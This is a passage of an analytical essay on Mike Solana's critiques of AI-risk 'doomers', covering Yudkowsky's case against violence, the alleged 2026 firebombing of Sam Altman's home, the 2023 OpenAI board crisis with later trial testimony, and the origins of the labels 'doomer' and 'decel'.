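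One reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that states can be capricious too, and that Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because the king had broken the country's norms, not because Parliament was part of the state. Another wondered whether coercion could work worldwide against a technology worth so much money. A third asked what people should do if the AI companies used their wealth to stop governments from acting. Yudkowsky's argument implies that private violence would still be useless in that case, and this is also his best reply to Solana's doubts about the doomers' sincerity.

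### Would a true believer turn violent?

Solana judges the doomers by their "revealed preferences", an economist's term for what people's behaviour shows they want. He starts with abortion, which he thinks is wrong but "grey", so he is pro-choice. He never really believed the people who called it murder, except those who planted pipe bombs at clinics. He asks why the others weren't planting bombs too, if they thought a factory down the block was killing newborn babies.

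Solana argues that people who truly believed someone nearby was killing innocents on a large scale would use violence to stop it. Doomers say that AI engineers are about to kill everyone but don't attack the engineers, so he concludes that doomers don't believe what they say. He notes that Yudkowsky prefers podcasts, and compares the doomers to people who warn about global warming but buy waterfront property. He thinks this alone casts doubt on most of what they prescribe.

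The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise about true believers is false. Whether people act on a belief also depends on what they think is permissible and what they think will work. A Quaker may be convinced that a war is mass murder and still refuse to shoot a general.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is mostly about which ways of stopping superhuman AI would work. He expects that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to close the lab, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it had planned to use. If one researcher died, somebody else would make the missing discovery a few months later. A ban that left out one country would also fail, because a superhuman AI built there could kill people everywhere. Yudkowsky compares violence in these circumstances to a desperate parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer,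 a terrible act that would not help the child. He adds that people who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for agreements to limit the spread of the weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

This undermines the comparison with abortion. A bomber who considers abortion murder might believe that closing a clinic saved a life for each abortion it prevented. But in Yudkowsky's view of AI, slowing one company saves nobody if another finishes the work. If only governments can stop the work, a sincere believer has a good reason to spend his time trying to persuade people, including on podcasts.

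In his reply, Yudkowsky grants that shutting down 5% of AI research would gain slightly more time, so his argument requires violence to hurt his cause more than the delay helps it. He says that, statistically, nonviolent movements succeed more often. One of his readers cited a narrower finding by Orazani and colleagues, who in 2021 pooled experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Nonviolent protest raised sympathy for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect in either direction. That supports choosing peaceful methods, but it doesn't show that violence reliably reduces sympathy for a movement.

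Some readers were also uneasy that Yudkowsky's argument about effectiveness seemed to leave open whether he would favour violence if it worked. He said he would not, and referred them to an older essay in which he argues that the ends don't justify the means among humans. He therefore has both a moral and a practical reason to reject violence, and either would be enough to defeat Solana's inference.

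Solana is more persuasive about casual believers. People who say AI will soon kill everyone and then take out a thirty-year mortgage may well believe it less than they claim. But readiness to commit violence is a bad test of sincerity, and proposing it is dangerous because someone desperate to prove he is sincere might become violent.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Solana was worried about "crazy people" looking for a reason to do something crazy, though he didn't expect Yudkowsky to take up arms. He ended by telling the doomers, "You're going to get someone killed." Three years later, prosecutors accused a man who feared extinction by AI of trying to kill Altman.

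In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI special agent Alexis Villalobos alleged under oath that Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses belonging to Altman in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, starting a fire at the top of a driveway gate. Moreno-Gama allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m., struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. According to the complaint, police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt at either place, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

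Moreno-Gama, who was 20 and came from Spring, Texas, was also carrying a three-part document. Villalobos alleges that in the first part, "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama wrote of having killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama explained that since he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Solana had applied the same standard of sincerity to the people who bombed clinics, although nothing in the complaint suggests that Moreno-Gama had read him.

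Moreno-Gama faces state charges in California, including attempted arson and the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. He also faces two federal charges, attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reported in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

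Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In June, police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. At a hearing on 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

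### Rhetoric and responsibility

The attack drew attention to two activist groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. Both condemned it and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. But PauseAI told the Associated Press that he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and wrote in early December that it was "time to actually act", according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). A moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence.

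A straightforward argument for blaming the rhetoric is that if enough people hear that a few companies are about to kill everyone, one of them may eventually decide to attack those companies. Moreno-Gama's document dealt with extinction at length, and Newsday (2026) reported that even his lawyer said he had advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger from AI before what she called a mental health crisis. Solana had warned of almost exactly this, but his warning was about the airstrike passage in particular, and the federal complaint contains nothing about airstrikes, data centres or Yudkowsky. If the allegations are true, the idea that seems to have mattered to Moreno-Gama was that AI threatens humanity, which the AI companies had also been spreading. Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

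After the attack, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The journalist Casey Newton argued that the people building AI had helped create the public's hostility by insisting for years that AI was imminent and dangerous. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, quoted Newton and also reported a comment by Solana, who this time criticised the press. He thought publishing photographs of Altman's home while the attacks were in the news contributed to the violence.

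Within three days of the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home, somebody fired a gun at the house, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (2026). That spring, someone also fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre project, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026). People can oppose a data centre in their city for many reasons other than a belief that AI will end the world, so less talk of extinction would not necessarily stop such attacks.

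Some critics called the warnings about AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence likely without directing anyone in particular to commit it. Yudkowsky replied that a movement's leaders should tell their followers not to be violent, and that his side's leaders do, but that no movement can control every disturbed person who hears its message. He added that society can't stop discussing a serious danger because a stranger might react badly. He wrote that he wanted Altman to have nothing to fear beyond the ordinary force of the law, and accused some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, of taunting opponents for not being violent.

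Yudkowsky is right that a crime by someone who believes an argument doesn't make the argument false. Speakers still have some responsibility for foreseeable reactions, and the more certain they are that everyone is about to die, the more clearly they need to tell listeners what not to do. They should take care over how they warn people rather than keep quiet. Solana's own example supports this, since he said openly that abortion was wrong even though others who believed that had planted bombs.

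## The OpenAI board crisis and the labels "doomer" and "decel"

In April 2023 Solana dismissively called the people who feared AI a niche subculture. In November OpenAI's board, which included two directors with ties to effective altruism, fired Sam Altman. Solana concluded that the subculture had almost wrecked OpenAI, which he called possibly the world's most important company.

### Five days in November

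OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. OpenAI (2023) said Altman was dismissed because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

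They gave no examples, and employees revolted. Brockman resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to bring Altman back. Altman texted her to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". The exchange came out at a trial in 2026, and *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) described it as a source of countless memes. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman got his job back five days after the firing. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

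### Solana's explanation

As soon as the crisis ended, Solana blamed it in *OpenAI, the Complete Story* on "a handful of decel cult members" who had "hacked" the non-profit. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is a hostile term for someone who wants AI development slowed. Much of the piece is comedy. Solana calls Toner the "decel queen of darkness" and the directors a "board from atheist hell". But he also offers a theory about why four people would endanger a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

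Solana first notes that directors of an ordinary company usually gain when it prospers, while OpenAI's directors answered to a charitable mission. He also reports that three of the nine directors had left earlier in 2023 and that the remaining six could not agree on replacements. He then says that Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and that McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, a charity closely tied to the effective altruism movement. He links both women to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

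These facts are on record, though the account is imprecise about how closely the two women were tied to Open Philanthropy. Solana goes on to infer that because the directors had no money at stake, they must have wanted status, and only from other effective altruists. He writes that few men have more status in that world than Yudkowsky, the "atheist Pope of Rationalism". He does allow that, taken at their word, these people "really do just think they're saving the world".

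His argument depends on the false claim that no director held equity in the company. OpenAI had said this only about its independent directors, who did not include Sutskever. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that Sutskever owned $4 billion in vested shares when the board fired Altman. He had more to lose than almost anyone, so the absence of a financial motive cannot explain his vote.

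The vote count is also a problem for the theory, because Toner and McCauley could not have removed anybody without Sutskever and D'Angelo. Solana links neither man to an effective altruist organisation. He wonders whether the others had persuaded Sutskever, and he calls D'Angelo "arguably sane".

The directors had no equity, but they may have voted as they did because they thought it was their job, rather than for status. Directors of charities normally own nothing in them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Elon Musk's lawyers paid as a witness, testified in 2026 that a charity's board has a duty to the mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it.

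### What came out later

Much of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission. The people involved had to answer questions under oath. They had reputations to protect, and some had competing businesses, but their accounts agree on many points.

The complaint began with Sutskever. In his October 2025 testimony, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he describes a 52-page memo that he sent to the three independent directors at their request. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year, but he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Sutskever's delay supports Solana's account of the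 vacant seats, in which Altman's mistake was to lose control of who sat on the board.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, who ran the company's technology, so the crisis was not a plot by outsiders. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her stories with the other people in them, and that he had only second-hand knowledge of one episode, about whether a new model had to go before an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's later testimony about what appears to be the same episode. She said Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review. She also complained that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

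Toner spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single cause. According to live coverage of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the launch. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, had already answered this complaint in The Economist in 2024. They said that ChatGPT came out as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

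Altman conceded "misunderstandings" but told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned the non-profit's mission, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had misled the board.

Solana had summed up the board's grievance as "Sam was a bad texter", but later findings undercut that joke. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board's statement about candour "accurately recounted" its reasons for firing Altman. The new directors wanted Altman to stay, so they had little incentive to publish a finding that favoured the people who had fired him.

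Other parts of the summary support Solana's low opinion of how the board behaved. The board acted hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and did not foresee that removing him would destabilize the company. WilmerHale thought Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Even Murati, whose complaints filled the memo, wanted Altman back and thought nobody could trust the process.

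### Whether safety had anything to do with it

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. One would expect a decel cult to have fired him in order to slow AI down. Shear (2023) had already written, on the night he took over, that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He had asked about the reasons before accepting the job, and added that he wouldn't have been crazy enough to take it without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

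The word "specific" leaves open the possibility that safety mattered in some other way. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Business Insider reported that Toner and McCauley stood by the firing in a May 2024 article in The Economist, where they wrote that Altman had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols". Safety therefore mattered indirectly. The directors believed they were overseeing a dangerous technology and depended on one man for information about it. Someone who thinks AI is harmless might have tolerated that for longer, so the directors' beliefs about risk probably affected the decision, but this is very different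 from a cult deciding to "ritually castrate the company".

### Toner and Anthropic

Two episodes support Solana better. He reported, citing The New York Times, that Toner had told an executive that OpenAI's destruction would fulfil her mission as a director. Sutskever confirmed the substance under oath, testifying that executives had warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more bluntly.

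Toner's remark is easier to understand alongside OpenAI's charter, which promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it if that rival gets close to AGI first. The company was supposed to be a means of making AGI benefit humanity. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but his answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. Her remark was still a terrible thing to tell executives who were trying to save the company, and it gave them good reason to think the board did not care whether the company survived.

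The other episode concerns Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman tried to have her removed from the board over it. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported her removal. He also testified that on the weekend after the firing the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that none of the others were opposed. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disagreed that board members other than Sutskever were supportive. Both agree that the call took place. Solana didn't know about it when he called the link to Anthropic "apparently" tenuous. The call makes his suspicion look more reasonable, though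 the talks came after the firing and ended very quickly.

### The Pope and the cult

Solana's evidence for Yudkowsky's influence is two of Yudkowsky's online posts. Yudkowsky commented on Altman's removal while Murati was briefly in charge, and he later denied having influence over the board when, by Solana's account, nobody had asked. Solana treats both posts as signs of influence, so only silence could have counted against his theory.

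Sutskever, Toner and McCauley did not cite Yudkowsky in the reasons they gave under oath. He wanted every lab to stop, and replacing one chief executive with another who would keep selling the same models falls far short of that. The directors may well have read him, as most people who work on AI risk have, but nobody has shown that they acted on his wishes or to win his approval.

Solana's comparison with religion goes beyond the claim about the board. He calls rationalism an atheist faith with sacred blog posts, and the fear of AI a doomsday cult that worships an all-powerful, evil god. The comparison partly fits. The rationalists have a founder whose writings newcomers are expected to read, a private vocabulary and a belief that the world may soon end. Many live and work among people who share that belief, which makes it hard to abandon. The community has also produced actual cults on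 its fringes. Members of one breakaway group, the Zizians, face murder charges, although the group had turned bitterly against mainstream rationalists.

The comparison fits these people's beliefs less well. They want nobody to build the machine, so they don't worship it. OpenAI and its competitors say they aim to build it, whereas no company is trying to bring about the Second Coming. A doomsday sect typically offers its members salvation, but Yudkowsky expects to die with everyone else. As with the charge of status-seeking, the resemblance doesn't show that the group is wrong about AI.

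### Cheering for Microsoft

Near the end, Solana criticises his own side. Silicon Valley had reached a single opinion of the board within hours, and he mostly shared it, but it bothered him how loudly everyone agreed. People who loved start-ups were cheering while Microsoft prepared to absorb OpenAI's staff for approximately nothing. He asks what a centralising technology in Microsoft's hands would mean for censorship and competition, and why nobody seems to care. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he writes. He also asks the anonymous accounts that boasted of building a good god whether the machine would really be better off with a giant corporation tied to the government than with a "well-meaning 'Rationalist' freak show", and answers "yeah, probably".

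This is the best part of the essay, and it follows from his worry in *Chaos* about the few people who control the models. But he looks for hidden motives only behind the directors' votes, not behind the employees' threat to resign. The employees were about to sell some of their shares, and the firing put that sale at risk. Many of them no doubt admired Altman as well.

His unease about Microsoft had some basis. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had not demanded Altman's return and had only tried to stabilise OpenAI, while planning to hire its people if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Zilis remembered Nadella boasting at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and found it terrifying. Whatever Nadella intended, his job offer let the employees leave together, which left the board with little real power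 despite its legal authority. Solana had seen this at once when he wrote that the board could never win, even if it "won".

He also predicted that Altman would never lose control again and that "off will come the AI safety wheels". Altman was still in charge after the trial. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company disbanded her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping AI under human control.

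### Where the words came from

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s it described people who expected civilisation to collapse when oil ran short. In 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a gloomy young man in a woollen hat who smokes and has given up on the future. Rationalists gave people a reason to apply the word to AI, because they often asked one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe.

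By 2023 opponents with far larger audiences than Pirate Wires were using the word "doomer". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, published *Why AI Will Save the World* that June. He called concern about AI risk a cult and compared it to earlier apocalyptic movements. He wrote that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he listed "existential risk" among enemy ideas and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called a form of murder. The test Solana had applied to abortion and AI in April would imply that Andreessen did not mean this unless he attacked regulators.

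"Decel" came from effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 partly as a parody of effective altruism. Its followers used the word for anyone they saw as an obstacle to technological progress, and its resemblance to "incel" was part of its appeal. There is no good evidence that Solana or Pirate Wires coined "doomer" or "decel" or did much to spread either term.

Solana's own usage changed over the year. In the April essay, doomers are people who expect AI to kill everyone: Yudkowsky first, then his fans, and then the respectable technologists who agree with them. In the November essay, "doomer" appears once, for Shear, while "decel" appears about ten times. That essay opens with a parody of an anti-racist slogan, saying it is not enough to be non-decel. Unlike "doomer", which describes a belief about the future, "decel" describes someone who wants to interfere with other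 people's work. The word suited a story about a boardroom, but by using it Solana assumed what he needed to show, that the directors had meant to slow the company down.

Most people given these labels prefer to talk about AI safety. "Doomer" suggests somebody who has given up, which doesn't describe those campaigning for legislation. A few have adopted the “doomer” label anyway, including the entrepreneur Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme called *Doom Debates*.

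In 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex", meaning the network of funders and advocacy groups pressing for rules on AI. He had a point, because a few wealthy donors, above all Moskovitz, have paid for much of that work. That summer Sacks also said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, arguing that the leading models were performing at similar levels and that none had improved itself and become far more capable than the rest. That argument counts against only one forecast of how AI would develop, and people can want companies to report accidents without ever having believed that forecast.

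### Who is in the category

Shear is a good example of how the labels oversimplify people's views. Solana had grounds for calling him a doomer, since earlier in 2023 Shear had put the chance of disaster between 5% and 50% and said that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, he would like it to move at one or two. But Shear took the job on condition that OpenAI keep selling its models, and when Altman returned, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result", as Fortune (2023) reported.

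Toner, the supposed queen of the decels, has mainly asked for outside supervision. She and McCauley argued in their article that self-regulation would be "unenforceable" under the pressure of profit, and she wanted governments to step in, according to TIME (2024). In a talk reported by OODA Loop, she recommended that companies report AI incidents, much as investigators collect information after plane crashes. Such rules might slow a company a little, as they do an airline, but people who propose them are not asking companies to stop developing AI.

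The labels "doomer" and "decel" cover both the signers of the pause letter, who asked for six months, and Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite ban. Showing that his proposal for airstrikes is reckless doesn't discredit a proposal for incident reports. Grouping these people together can also help campaigners for a total ban, who may claim the support of everyone who has ever signed a warning about AI, including Altman, who kept building it after he signed.
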